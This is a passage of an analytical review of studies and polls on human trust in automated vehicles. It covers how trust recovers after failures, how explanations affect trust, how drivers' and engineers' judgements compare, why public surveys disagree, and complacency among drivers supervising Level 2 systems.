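Among the early group, trust dropped after the first failure. It was already rising 10 seconds after the end of the second, and it eventually recovered fully. The fall was quicker than the recovery, as the trust-updating rule assumes. Drivers also watched the road more when the car failed, but they went back to the video as soon as it was driving normally again, while their trust was still recovering. (The paper's conclusion says at one point that monitoring fell after the failure, but its results show that it rose.)

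Ebinger and colleagues expected an early failure to reduce trust more than a late one, because new users understand the system less well. Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. Timing could still matter a good deal, because with 20 drivers in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop about 12 percentage points larger after early failures to one about 19 points larger after late failures.

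Whether the full recovery was warranted depends on what the drivers could have known. After the second failure, the early group travelled about 23.6 kilometres, or 11 minutes, without another. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 per 23.6 kilometres, so the drivers could not rule out that the car would veer into the next lane about every 8 kilometres, or every four minutes.

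By the end, the drivers trusted the car as much as they had before the first failure, although they now knew that this version could leave its lane. In hindsight their trust was justified, because the researchers had programmed no more failures, but nobody had told the drivers what caused the swerves or that the cause had gone. Given what they knew, trusting the car as much as before would be reasonable only if they had trusted it too little to begin with. Ebinger and colleagues see the slow return of trust as a drawback, since drivers lose the benefits of automation in the meantime, and they recommend helping drivers to recalibrate their trust. Telling drivers whether the fault persists would help, but simply reassuring them could make their trust recover before it should.

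Trust also recovered in a real vehicle. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023) describes trials by Jaguar Land Rover with a driverless pod that travelled at no more than 6 miles per hour. On the fifth of nine short rides, the pod drove towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped abruptly about 15 centimetres away and then lost all power. The wall was a fabric sheet, and the pod was following a programmed route. The 25 passengers trusted the pod less after this ride, but by the seventh ride they trusted it more than they had just before the incident.

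Another 25 people had the same near miss on their first ride. Their trust fell by about as much but took roughly seven rides to return to its starting level. After seven rides, everyone in both groups had experienced six good rides and one bad one, but the late group's trust had recovered much further. People were evidently judging the pod by more than its overall record. Proctor suggests that four good rides had led the late group to see the failure as a momentary glitch. After nine rides, the two groups' trust was the same.

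These results fit with those of Ebinger and colleagues, who also found that timing made little difference to the initial drop but did not test recovery after a late failure. Proctor's trials were small, though, and the paper reports no statistical tests. The two groups also came from separate trials, so they may have differed in other ways.

Researchers at Ulm University in Germany studied malfunctions and takeover requests. In their first simulator experiment, 31 people played Tetris while a Level 3 car drove them along a motorway. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned halfway through. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but rose to 5.74 after the car's next overtaking manoeuvre. By the end of the main drive, they trusted the car about as much as those who had no malfunction.

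Part of that drop may have come from the questionnaire, which was longer immediately after the malfunction than before it or later. Trust also fell at that point in the group with no malfunction, but only by 0.11, so the malfunction probably caused most of the other group's drop.

Takeover requests also lowered trust, which fell across all participants from 5.52 to 5.28 after the first request and then returned to 5.52. After a second request, trust fell from 5.86 to 5.47, then to 5.27 at the last rating, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have recovered. This is odd if trust follows performance, because a Level 3 car that asks for help when it reaches its limits is working as designed. Drivers may have learned from the request that the car had more limits than they thought. Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022), in *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers’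 behaviour*, cite studies by Hergeth and colleagues in which takeover requests did not reduce trust, perhaps because drivers regarded them as a normal feature.

### Why an expected failure may cost less trust

The Ulm researchers' second experiment tested whether advance information would protect trust. They told some participants that reflections, such as those from the white side of a truck, could interfere with the sensors and cause the car to make a safe stop. These participants also experienced such a stop in practice. When the malfunction came, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among the 11 unprepared participants, but only from 5.75 to 5.67 among the 12 prepared ones.

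Trust fell significantly in the unprepared group but not in the prepared one. This is limited evidence that the preparation made a difference, because the groups were small and the researchers did not report a direct test of whether the two drops differed. The preparation combined an explanation with a rehearsal. The explanation may have mattered more, because everyone in the first experiment had rehearsed a malfunction without hearing the reason for it, and trust still fell by 0.63. However, the two experiments also differed in other ways.

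One reason an explanation might help is that it changes what a failure reveals about the car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that the car is sound and not faulty. The driver believes that a sound car makes a needless stop on 1% of drives and a faulty one on 20%. After one such stop,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of a stop if sound}}{\text{chance of a stop if faulty}} = 9 \times \frac{0.01}{0.20} = 0.45$$

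The driver's confidence that the car is sound falls from 90% to 31%. Suppose instead that the sun is low, and the driver has learned that even a sound car stops needlessly on 10% of drives in low sun. The new odds are $9 \times 0.10/0.20 = 4.5$, and confidence falls only to 82%, because the stop is now weaker evidence of a fault.

Drivers also learn from an explanation where to expect the next failure, in this case near white trucks. Both benefits depend on the explanation being true. If a company blamed reflections for a software fault, its customers would keep trusting the car when they should not.

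Advance information should also lower trust at the start if it reveals weaknesses that people had not thought of. In the Ulm experiment, trust before the main drive did not differ significantly between people who had the information (5.19) and those who did not (5.33). The information may have limited the loss of trust without making trust more accurate.

*Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018) examined accuracy more directly by using two systems of different quality. Participants sat in the passenger seat of a simulated Level 4 car with an emergency-stop button and met five hazards on each complete ride, such as a pedestrian who suddenly changed direction. The weak system could handle one of the five hazards, and the strong system could handle four. Participants earned points for time spent in automated mode and for necessary stops. They lost points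 for needless stops and, most of all, for crashes.

Of the 48 people who completed the study, 33 rode twice with the same system (21 with the weak one and 12 with the strong one). Before the second ride, a researcher read them a script about what the system could and could not do, and why. According to one script, the supplier had saved money by using a low-quality camera, which had difficulty in fog, rain and bright light. The other 15 tried both systems without this information, and their trust did not change significantly between rides.

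| | Weak system, before information | Weak system, after | Strong system, before information | Strong system, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (0 to 100) | 32.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| Needless stops per ride | 0.47 | 2.67 | 2.41 | 1.67 |

All 21 people with the weak system crashed on the first ride, but only 8 crashed on the second. With the strong system, the numbers of crashes and needless stops did not change significantly. The information seems to have made the weak system safer to use, although practice may also have helped, because the informed ride always came second. Needless stops with the weak system increased on the second ride, partly because crashes had ended everyone's first ride early and left less time for such stops.

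The trust ratings are a problem for the claim that information calibrated trust. Before people had the information, they rated the strong system 21.8 points higher than the weak one. Afterwards the gap was only 5.1 points, although one system still handled four times as many hazards as the other. By the measure of gain used earlier for displays, the result is $5.1 - 21.8 = -16.7$, so the ratings distinguished less well between the systems, not better. (The change in the gap narrowly missed statistical significance.)

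The wording of the question may explain this. Khastgir and colleagues told participants that trusting a system meant believing that it does what its maker advertises. By that definition, someone who has heard that a car cannot cope with fog and then sees it fail in fog could reasonably report high trust in it. They might also stop the car sooner when fog appears. The fall in crashes suggests that people's reliance became better calibrated, even though their trust ratings did not.

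### Comparing users with engineers

*Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?* (Walker, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) compared users' trust in a car with its engineers' judgements of it. Three engineers developing an automated Renault Twizy for a Dutch university campus rated how reliably it would handle nine urban scenes. Then 62 students and employees of the University of Twente rode towards the same scenes in a simulator. The researchers paused each ride just before the car had to deal with the situation and asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how sure they were that it would cope.

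| Scene | Users' median | Engineers' median | Users' trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary bus | 3 | 4 | Too low |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 3 | 4 | Too low |
| Roadblock | 3 | 4 | Too low |
| Junction with a crossing truck | 4 | 3 | Too high |
| Uphill road with possible oncoming traffic | 5 | 4 | Too high |
| Cones, a curve, another car, a roundabout | 4 for each | 4 for each | No significant difference |

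Averaged over the nine scenes, the medians are 3.8 for users and 3.9 for engineers. Overall trust alone would have shown almost perfect agreement, although the two groups differed significantly in five scenes. The comparison tests calibration more directly than a trust score alone because the engineers provide a separate judgement of the car for each scene, on a similar scale. It can therefore reveal overtrust and undertrust in the same people, and it tests what Lee and See call resolution.

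The mismatch between users and engineers at the junction is the more worrying one. Most users thought the car would cross safely, while the engineers worried that it might not detect the truck. Users seem to have assumed that an object they could easily see would be easy for the sensors to detect. At the roadblock, many users were unsure what the car would do after detecting the barrier, because it would have to turn round and find another route. Showing them its planned path might have helped.

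The engineers' ratings are still opinions about a car that was not yet ready for road tests. The engineers disagreed about the roundabout, so the users' agreement with the median there is not good evidence of calibration. The published median of 4 and the large spread imply that one of the three engineers gave it the lowest rating, meaning that the car could not handle it safely. The engineers also judged the scenes from above, while the users saw them from the driver's seat.

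Another result suggests that trust can easily grow without evidence. Users' general trust in automated vehicles rose from 4.13 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale over the session, although, because of the pauses, they only saw the car approach the nine situations and never saw it deal with any of them.

### Starting trust and personality

How much people trust an automated car before their first drive may affect how closely they watch the road. Manchon and colleagues measured the trust of 90 potential participants and invited the 20 with the highest scores and the 20 with the lowest to ride in a simulated Level 4 car on a motorway. The high-trust group spent less time watching the road and more on other activities. Trust rose in both groups.

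Selecting drivers with extreme trust scores makes a difference easier to find but exaggerates how much starting trust matters among ordinary drivers. People with unusually low scores tend to score higher when asked again, even if nothing has changed, so some of the rise in the distrustful group may not be due to the drive. Fourteen of the 20 trustful drivers were men and 14 of the 20 distrustful drivers were women, so other differences between the men and women in the sample could explain part of the result.

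Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, found no reliable link between drivers' initial trust and either how closely they monitored the car or how well they detected hazards. The sample was 30 men aged 18 to 26, all new to driver assistance. With so few people, only correlations above about 0.36 would have been significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

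Tang and colleagues did find that men who trusted other people more trusted automation less, but braked more slowly under partial automation than when driving manually. They call this "social complacency", meaning that these drivers treat the car as a teammate and leave the work to it even though they say they distrust it. This explanation is speculative. Trust in other people accounted for only about 15% of the variation in this slowing, and the researchers examined dozens of correlations, a few of which would be significant by chance. Everyone also completed the conditions in the same order, with partial automation last. The finding needs repeating in a larger sample that includes women and older drivers before anyone uses it to decide which drivers need stronger warnings.

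### Failures in the laboratory and on the road

The failures in these experiments were far more frequent than any manufacturer could accept. In Ebinger and colleagues' experiment, the car left its lane twice in 33 kilometres. At that rate, this would happen about 600 times a year to a driver covering 10,000 kilometres of motorway annually. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the automation failed to deal with a real hazard in 5 of every 20 trials. Experimenters need frequent failures because they have each person for only an hour or two, but participants soon learn from these failures that watching the road is worthwhile. Drivers whose car has worked for months have learned the opposite, and researchers can find out how well these drivers keep paying attention only by observing them on real roads.

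Asking people to rate their trust every few minutes may also make them more watchful, because it gives them a reason to keep assessing the car. Ordinary drivers therefore probably notice failures and adjust to them more slowly than participants in the experiments did.

Participants also know that they cannot be hurt. Researchers have tried to compensate by putting pay, points or a prize at stake, but losing part of a fee is a poor substitute for the danger of a swerve at 130 kilometres per hour. The near miss in Proctor's pod was more convincing, though the pod was moving only at walking pace or slightly faster. The lack of danger could make trust recover faster than it would on the road, because the failure has no lasting consequences. Participants also keep riding after a failure because the session continues, whereas an owner might stop using the system and so never regain trust in it.

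None of the experiments on recovery brought the original fault back after trust had returned. Researchers could repair the fault for half the drivers and leave it in place for the rest, with a long stretch of good driving before it could recur. If trust and monitoring recovered equally in both groups, drivers would be responding to the time since the last failure rather than to the repair. Telling some drivers in each group whether the fault had been repaired would show whether information can correct this mistake.

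## Surveys of what the public trusts and whom

Few people have ridden in a driverless car, and fewer have taken part in an experiment on one, but anyone can have an opinion about whether such cars belong on the road. Researchers use polls to count how many people hold a view, and questionnaire studies to look for patterns among the answers, such as whether people who find the technology understandable are also more willing to use it.

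### What a path coefficient means

In a typical questionnaire study, people rate statements such as "I trust that the technology is reliable" from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Researchers group statements whose ratings tend to rise and fall together, and treat each group as a measure of something they cannot observe directly, such as trust. They then draw arrows between these quantities to represent their theory, and estimate a number for each arrow, called a path coefficient. The whole method is called structural equation modelling.

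A path coefficient is the predicted difference in one quantity, in standard deviations, when another is one standard deviation higher and the other influences in the model stay the same. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ. Suppose the path from trust to intended use has a coefficient of 0.4, and ratings of intention on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5. If one person's trust is one standard deviation higher than another's, the model predicts that the first person's intention rating will be 0.6 points higher (0.4 × 1.5).

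According to *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, Choi and Ji identified system transparency, technical competence and situation management as important foundations of trust. They also found that trust substantially helped to explain whether people intended to adopt automated vehicles. System transparency corresponds roughly to Lee and See's process information, and technical competence to their performance information. Situation management is the belief that one can regain control when necessary, which applies better to a private car with a steering wheel than to a robotaxi.

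Later studies also link trust to intended use. *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles*, a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies, found that people with more trust had stronger intentions to use the vehicles. People who knew more about the vehicles had weaker intentions, perhaps because they also knew more about failures. Researchers disagree about how much trust matters by itself. It is the strongest influence on intended use in some models and a minor one in others, partly because trust overlaps with the expectation that the vehicle will be useful.

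None of these models can establish what causes what. Suppose that perceived transparency has a correlation of 0.5 with trust, and trust has a correlation of 0.6 with intended use. If transparency raises trust and trust raises intended use, with no other connection between them, then transparency and intended use should have a correlation of

$$0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$$

A survey that finds 0.30 fits this theory and its reverse equally well. In the reverse theory, people who have already decided to ride come to trust the car and then persuade themselves that they understand it. The result also fits a third theory, in which trust comes first and influences both of the other answers. The researchers choose the direction of the arrows, and they cannot tell from the data whether they chose correctly.

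People also answer all the questions in one sitting, so anyone who tends to agree with statements or likes new technology will give high ratings throughout. An experiment avoids these problems by assigning people at random to get the information or not. Colley and colleagues found that trust was about a third of a standard deviation higher among people who saw the car's planned path. That result is better evidence about disclosure than a larger path coefficient from a survey would be.

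### A questionnaire in a city with robotaxis

Cai and Wang (2025), in *From Trial to Deployment*, surveyed people in Wuhan, China, where the technology company Baidu runs a large robotaxi service. Many other questionnaire studies ask people to imagine a service they have never seen. Of the 336 people whose answers Cai and Wang used, 60% had ridden in a Baidu robotaxi. Each person ranked a robotaxi, an ordinary taxi, public transport and a private car for ten trips across the city, with prices and journey times taken from real services. The researchers then used six factors to predict how often each person ranked the robotaxi first.

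Cai and Wang's estimates are much too uncertain to support their conclusion that cost and intention are the strongest influences on adoption. The largest path coefficient, 0.79, was for what they call cost sensitivity. Its t-value, which compares an estimate with its uncertainty, was only 0.44, and researchers usually want a t-value of about 2 before they conclude that an effect differs from zero. The 95% confidence interval implied by that t-value runs from about −2.7 to 4.3, so the true effect could be zero or large in either direction. The second-largest positive coefficient, 0.29 for intention to use robotaxis, had a t-value of 0.42.

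The coefficient linking trust to policy support was negative, but this does not show that trust reduces support. Trust and intention overlap, and a model can divide the shared effect of overlapping factors among them almost arbitrarily, giving some the wrong sign. Cai and Wang also report that the model fits the data well overall, but this means only that it reproduces the correlations among the answers, not that any particular coefficient is reliable.

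The factors are hard to interpret. The main statement behind "cost sensitivity" was that the person would keep using robotaxis even if they cost as much as ordinary taxis or slightly more, but someone who agrees with this is less sensitive to cost. The trust factor combines confidence in the technology with support for government funding and safety regulation, so it cannot show whether trust in the car and trust in the authorities have different effects.

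About 66% of respondents agreed that robotaxis were safe, and 65% agreed that their operation was transparent and understandable. Few passengers could have inspected the software, so those who called the operation transparent were probably describing cars that behaved as they expected. A vehicle can therefore seem transparent to passengers who cannot see how its software works.

However, 77% agreed that existing laws and oversight were insufficient, and 85% wanted regulations to ensure safe use. Many respondents must therefore have considered the cars safe and still wanted stricter supervision. The percentages probably overstate support for robotaxis in Wuhan as a whole, since the researchers collected about half of the original responses at robotaxi pick-up and drop-off points.

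### Trust in companies and authorities

A passenger cannot check how a company tests its cars or how often the cars get help from remote staff, so trust in the vehicle depends partly on trust in the company. In *Applied artificial intelligence and trust*, Hengstler, Enkel and Duelli (2016) used nine case studies from transport and medical technology to examine how firms try to earn trust. They conclude that trust has two parts that support each other: trust in the technology, and trust in the firm and how it communicates about the technology. They also argue for a democratic development process, which would presumably give outsiders some influence before the product is finished.

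Case studies of companies can show what firms do to win trust, but measuring how well it works on the public would require asking people before and after. Hengstler and colleagues aim to help firms increase trust, which good communication could do without improving the vehicle. Walker and colleagues' objection to maximising trust regardless of what the system can do therefore applies to companies as well as researchers.

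Interviews suggest that some people do distinguish trust in the company from trust in the car. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), nearly all of the 41 participants said that lack of trust made them less willing to adopt automated vehicles. Their most common worry was whether the car could drive safely and reliably. Some also distrusted the companies, worried about legal liability or thought the software might be under-tested. A better driving record would help with the first worry but would not settle who pays after a crash.

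People may also rely on the staff and officials around a vehicle. *A priori acceptance of automated rideshare services* surveyed 580 people about shared automated vehicles, with and without a safety operator on board. Those who trusted the safety operators saw less risk in the service, as did those who trusted the driving system, and people who saw less risk were more willing to use it. *Modeling behavioral intentions for sustainable adoption* studied 2,192 people and found that perceived support from the authorities, environmental concern and expected savings all helped predict attitudes towards using automated vehicles.

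Support from the authorities can mean promoting the technology or supervising it. In Wuhan, 78% of respondents wanted the government to fund the promotion of robotaxis, and even more wanted it to regulate them. The two roles can conflict, because a government that has paid for a robotaxi service may be reluctant to suspend it. Asking people only whether they feel the authorities support the technology does not show whether they would believe those authorities about a crash.

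Trust in one company also does not necessarily extend to another. Fox 7 Austin's *Poll* reports a survey of three Texas cities by the campaign group SAVE-US. People in Austin were the most likely to consider automated vehicles safe, at 36%, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Yet 73% of people in Austin said Tesla's robotaxi service should not operate, compared with 60% in Dallas and 65% in Houston. This is what Lee and See call specificity, applied to companies. The exact percentages warrant some caution because SAVE-US campaigns on the issue and chose the questions.

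### What people expect from rules and disclosure

Much of the polling on regulation comes from groups that want more of it. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026), a group that campaigns for minimum federal standards for driverless vehicles, commissioned a national poll of 2,023 adults in March 2026. Of these, 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said that their concerns would be addressed if companies had to meet minimum government safety requirements. The poll also asked about particular rules:

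| Proposed rule | Support | What it could give the public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards for remote staff who guide the vehicles | 79% | Some assurance about people whom passengers cannot see |
| Reporting of crashes and incidents to the federal government | 78% | Evidence for comparing companies with one another |
| A "vision test" for driverless cars | 76% | A check on whether the car can respond to people and objects in the road |
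| Disclosure of the conditions in which a vehicle can operate safely, and a ban on operating outside them | 74% | Knowledge of where the vehicle is likely to fail |

The four rules would do different things, yet support for them is almost the same. Support is also close to the 75% who wanted behind-the-wheel training for new truck drivers and the 72% who wanted devices to limit the speed of convicted dangerous drivers. Respondents seem to have approved of safety rules in general, so the poll is weak evidence about which rule would increase trust most. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also gives higher figures, such as 92% for the vision test, by leaving out people with no opinion.

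How much a test should reassure people depends on how often an unsafe car would pass it. Suppose a safe car passes a vision test 95% of the time. If an unsafe car would pass 90% of the time, a pass should hardly change anyone's mind, because it multiplies the odds that the car is safe by only about 1.06 (0.95/0.90). If an unsafe car would pass only 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 9.5. Most people cannot judge how strict a test is, so they have to trust whoever sets it.

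The same reasoning applies to a company's own statements. Texas requires companies to obtain authorisation for automated vehicles, but according to Fox 7 Austin they can self-certify that the vehicles obey traffic law and can reach a safe state after a failure. A company with an unsafe vehicle might sign as readily as one with a safe vehicle, particularly if it believed its vehicle was safe. An outside audit provides better evidence if the auditor can see the company's data and does not depend on the company's goodwill.

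Liability can make companies more careful even if passengers know nothing about the technology. In the SAVE-US poll, between 72% and 79% of people in the three cities supported mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions, and a majority thought manufacturers should bear some responsibility for crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Fining companies for every malfunction could discourage them from reporting malfunctions, so such fines depend on the crash reporting that 80% to 83% of the same people supported.

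Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues in JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) that engineering progress and public education will not be enough without transparent performance data, rules and clear accountability. The idea is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how much these would increase trust. The 61% in the Advocates poll were predicting how they would react to a rule that did not exist. A better test would be to tell a random half of respondents the results of an actual audit, then check whether they trust a well-performing company more, and a badly performing one less, than the other half do.

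### How many people would ride

Polls seem to disagree widely about how many Americans would accept a driverless car. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 7% would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one. In a 2026 study by Cox Automotive, which serves the car trade, 55% were open to using a robotaxi, Scripps News reported. The motoring organisation AAA found in January 2025 that 13% of drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

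Most of this disagreement comes from the questions. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, describe a university survey of 8,567 adults whose results are close to Pew's when one counts the same answers:

| Survey | Who answered | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 7% |
| Pew Research Center, same survey | 5,119 adults | At least somewhat comfortable riding | 23% |
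| Batur and Pendyala, February–March 2026 | 8,567 adults | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 25% |
| JD Power, April 2026 (industry) | 2,898 vehicle owners | Comfortable riding | Under 25% |
| Cox Automotive, 2026 (industry), in Scripps News | Americans | Open to using a robotaxi | 55% |

A person can be open to a ride without being comfortable on one, so someone nervous but curious could count as a supporter in Cox's survey and an opponent in Pew's. Pew found that 71% would be not too or not at all comfortable, including 43% who answered "not at all." A company seeking customers might reasonably look at the 55%, but the 43% is more relevant to whether voters would support a ban.

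People's answers also depend on what is at stake. JD Power found that 54% of respondents had high trust in a self-driving vehicle for picking up food, but only 31% for transporting children. The car would drive equally well on both trips, so the difference probably comes from how much harm people are willing to risk. Answers to survey questions about trust can therefore reflect who is in the car as well as how well people think it drives.

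Surveys show no clear trend in public trust over time. JD Power's index of public confidence was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, so better understanding does not seem to have brought more confidence. Enthusiasm may be rising, however. The share of Americans who were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars rose from 25% in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), conducted that September, to 32% in its *Driverless Cars* (2026), conducted in May. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the seven-point rise, but two surveys are too few to establish a trend.

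In AAA's surveys, drivers' trust in self-driving vehicles fell sharply after 2022 and then partly recovered. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports that the share of drivers who were afraid to ride in one rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then slipped to 66% in 2024. My Central Oregon's *AAA* gives 61% for January 2025. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports that the share who would trust the vehicles was 15% in 2022, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. If the 2024 survey had about as many respondents as the 2025 survey's 888, the margin of error on the rise in trust between them is about four points, as large as the rise itself.

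Discomfort is at least as common in Britain. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (2026) found Britons the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. In a separate YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 79% had little or no trust in driverless taxis, and 59% would not feel comfortable in one under any circumstances. These figures are not directly comparable with the 66% in Wuhan who called robotaxis safe, because most of the Wuhan sample had used the service.

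### Why one survey finds 5% and another 18%

Pew found that 5% of American adults had ridden in a driverless car. Batur and Pendyala put the figure at 7%, but Cox found that 18% had used a robotaxi. With roughly 265 million adults in the United States, that is about 13 million riders by Pew's figure and 48 million by Cox's. Sampling error cannot explain the gap between Pew and Cox unless Cox's sample was tiny.

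The wording makes the gap harder to explain. Everyone who has used a driverless robotaxi has ridden in a driverless car, so Cox's question should produce a lower figure than Pew's. Some of Cox's respondents may have counted rides with a safety driver, or ordinary taxi rides in cars with driver assistance. Such confusion is probably common, since 42% of respondents in JD Power's survey could not correctly identify full automation.

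Careless answers can also inflate the figure for a rare experience, because many more people can wrongly say yes than wrongly say no. But they are unlikely to be the main reason for Cox's 18%. If the true figure were 5%, about 29% of Cox's respondents would have had to answer at random to produce that result.

The results most likely differ because the surveys reached different people. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel and reports that its results represent all American adults. The news reports of Cox's study give neither the sample size nor the method of recruitment. If Cox recruited car shoppers or online survey volunteers, it could easily have reached more city dwellers and people interested in technology. Cox may also have run its survey later in the year, but a few months of growth would hardly triple the number of riders. Pew's estimate therefore seems better for the whole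 country, particularly as the university survey came close to it.

### The gap between riders and non-riders

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable riding in one than people who have not. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of people who had never ridden in one. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, which also counted people who were somewhat comfortable, the figures were 72% and 21%. Batur and Pendyala call experience the strongest predictor of comfort and write that it shapes people's attitudes. But experience may well predict comfort without shaping attitudes, because people who were already comfortable are more likely to take a ride.

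Self-selection alone could produce the whole gap between riders and non-riders in Pew's figures if being comfortable made people about nine times as likely to take a ride. Out of 1,000 adults, 50 have ridden, and 20 of those are comfortable. Of the 950 who have not ridden, about 48 are comfortable. So about 30% of comfortable people have ridden, compared with 3% of everyone else. At the other extreme, if riders started out no more comfortable than anyone else, riding raised the share who were comfortable from 5% to 40%.

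A ninefold difference is large but possible. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education or an associate degree (18.1% against 3.1%). Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 and over. The groups that ride more were also more comfortable with the technology. Where people live also matters, since only some cities have robotaxis. Comparing riders and non-riders of the same age, education and city would remove part of the selection, but people who chose to hail a robotaxi would still differ from neighbours who did not.

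There is also evidence that riding itself changes people's views. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* reports that 83% of the riders in Cox's survey said their perception had improved after a ride. This is more direct evidence than a comparison of riders with non-riders, but it relies on people remembering their earlier views, and all of them had been willing to try a ride. Oliveira and colleagues' pod passengers, who were also volunteers, did not have to recall their earlier views because they rated their trust after each ride, and their trust rose too.

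Both explanations are probably partly right, and the effect of experience is probably well below the full 35 points. It would probably be smaller still among people who refuse to ride, since they may be looking for different things. However, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Key factors capturing the willingness to use automated vehicles*, analysed 2,105 questionnaires from China and found that people who had used assisted driving were less inclined to use automated vehicles. Drivers who supervise an assistance system see its mistakes and have to correct them, while robotaxi passengers may notice only a smooth ride.

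A company opening in a new city could help settle the question by offering free rides to a random half of a sample of residents and surveying everyone a few months later. The comparison would have to include the people who turned down the offer, because leaving them out would reintroduce self-selection. Inviting only people on the company's waiting list would be easier, but would measure the effect only on people who already wanted a ride.

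Even if riding does make people more comfortable, it may not make their trust better calibrated. Ten rides without a serious failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as one in four, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Riders in Batur and Pendyala's survey were also about three times as likely as non-riders to say they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one, although a smooth ride gives a passenger little evidence about how the car would respond to someone stepping off the pavement.

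About three in four Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey thought that communities should have a say in how transport uses AI, and as many wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. People who had ridden in an automated car were just as likely to want these things as people who had not, so demands for oversight probably won't fade as more people try the cars.

### Objections that safer driving would not remove

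In an American poll reported by hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 32% said they would choose a human driver even if a robotaxi were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. Some of them may have distrusted the guarantee, while others may prefer human company or want to keep drivers in work. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 25% of people would be comfortable riding alone in a driverless car, but only 16% would be comfortable sharing one with strangers.

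The best evidence on economic concerns comes from a team led by Behram Wali at the University of California, San Diego, which analysed answers from 4,631 members of Pew's panel. According to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles*, about 85% believed that driverless cars would lead to job losses. Just over 46% thought the cars would widen the gap between higher- and lower-income people, while about 6% thought they would narrow it. More than 62% said they probably or definitely would not want to ride in one. KPBS does not say when Pew asked these questions, so the answers may predate the spread of robotaxis, and comparing them with Pew's 2026 figures would not reliably show a trend.

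Wali argues that people's willingness to ride in automated vehicles is directly tied to their fears about jobs and inequality. But people with more education, higher incomes or more awareness of the vehicles were both more willing to ride and more likely to expect harm to jobs and equality. Many people evidently think driverless cars will put others out of work and would ride in them anyway. The study is good evidence that unease about the cars extends beyond safety, but weaker evidence that fear of job losses keeps people from riding.

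This matters when polls are used to measure trust. Under Lee and See's definition, trust concerns whether the vehicle will help a person achieve their goals, and a taxi driver's goals include earning a living. The driver could be certain that a robotaxi will never hit anyone and still want it off the road. A good safety record would not show that this distrust is miscalibrated. Kenesei et al. (2025) contrast most consumers' view that automated vehicles are too risky with research suggesting that the vehicles could prevent almost 60% of accidents. Even if that estimate is right, it addresses only objections about accidents.

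The surveys may also underrepresent the people with the most to lose. Only about 20% of the ride-hailing drivers whom Cai and Wang approached in Wuhan agreed to take part, because they saw the robotaxis as competitors. About half of the other people approached agreed.

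## Drivers on public roads and the unintended consequences of use

An owner who supervises a partially automated (Level 2) car on the same commute every day may go months without needing to intervene. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with this kind of supervision in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Engineers automate the parts of a job that machines do reliably and leave a person to watch for whatever the machine can't handle. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and when one comes, they have to take over in the hardest conditions with little recent practice.

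### Watching a system that rarely fails

Attention fades when little happens, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. After two hours behind the same lorry, a driver may still be facing the road but take longer to notice that the lane ahead is closed.

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, report interviews with 103 Tesla users about two Level 2 systems. Autopilot steers and controls speed on highways, and FSD Beta was a test version of Full Self-Driving that also worked on city streets. One driver was listening to music on a long highway stretch when the car signalled and began to leave the highway. The driver took over, thinking the system had gone wrong, then saw from the map that this was the right exit. The car was following the requested route, but the driver had lost track of the route and could no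 longer predict what the car would do.

More reliable software makes such lapses more likely. In Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it’s making me dangerously complacent*, a journalist who has tested every version of Tesla's systems for over a decade writes that he now often travels hundreds of miles without intervening. He says he has become more complacent despite warning others about complacency for years. He cites data suggesting that version 14 goes a couple of thousand miles, or 30 to 40 hours of driving, between critical interventions. He also cites research that drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage after a system hands back control. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 160 to 250 metres in that time.

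He argues that the system has become more dangerous as it has improved. Whether that is right depends on two quantities:

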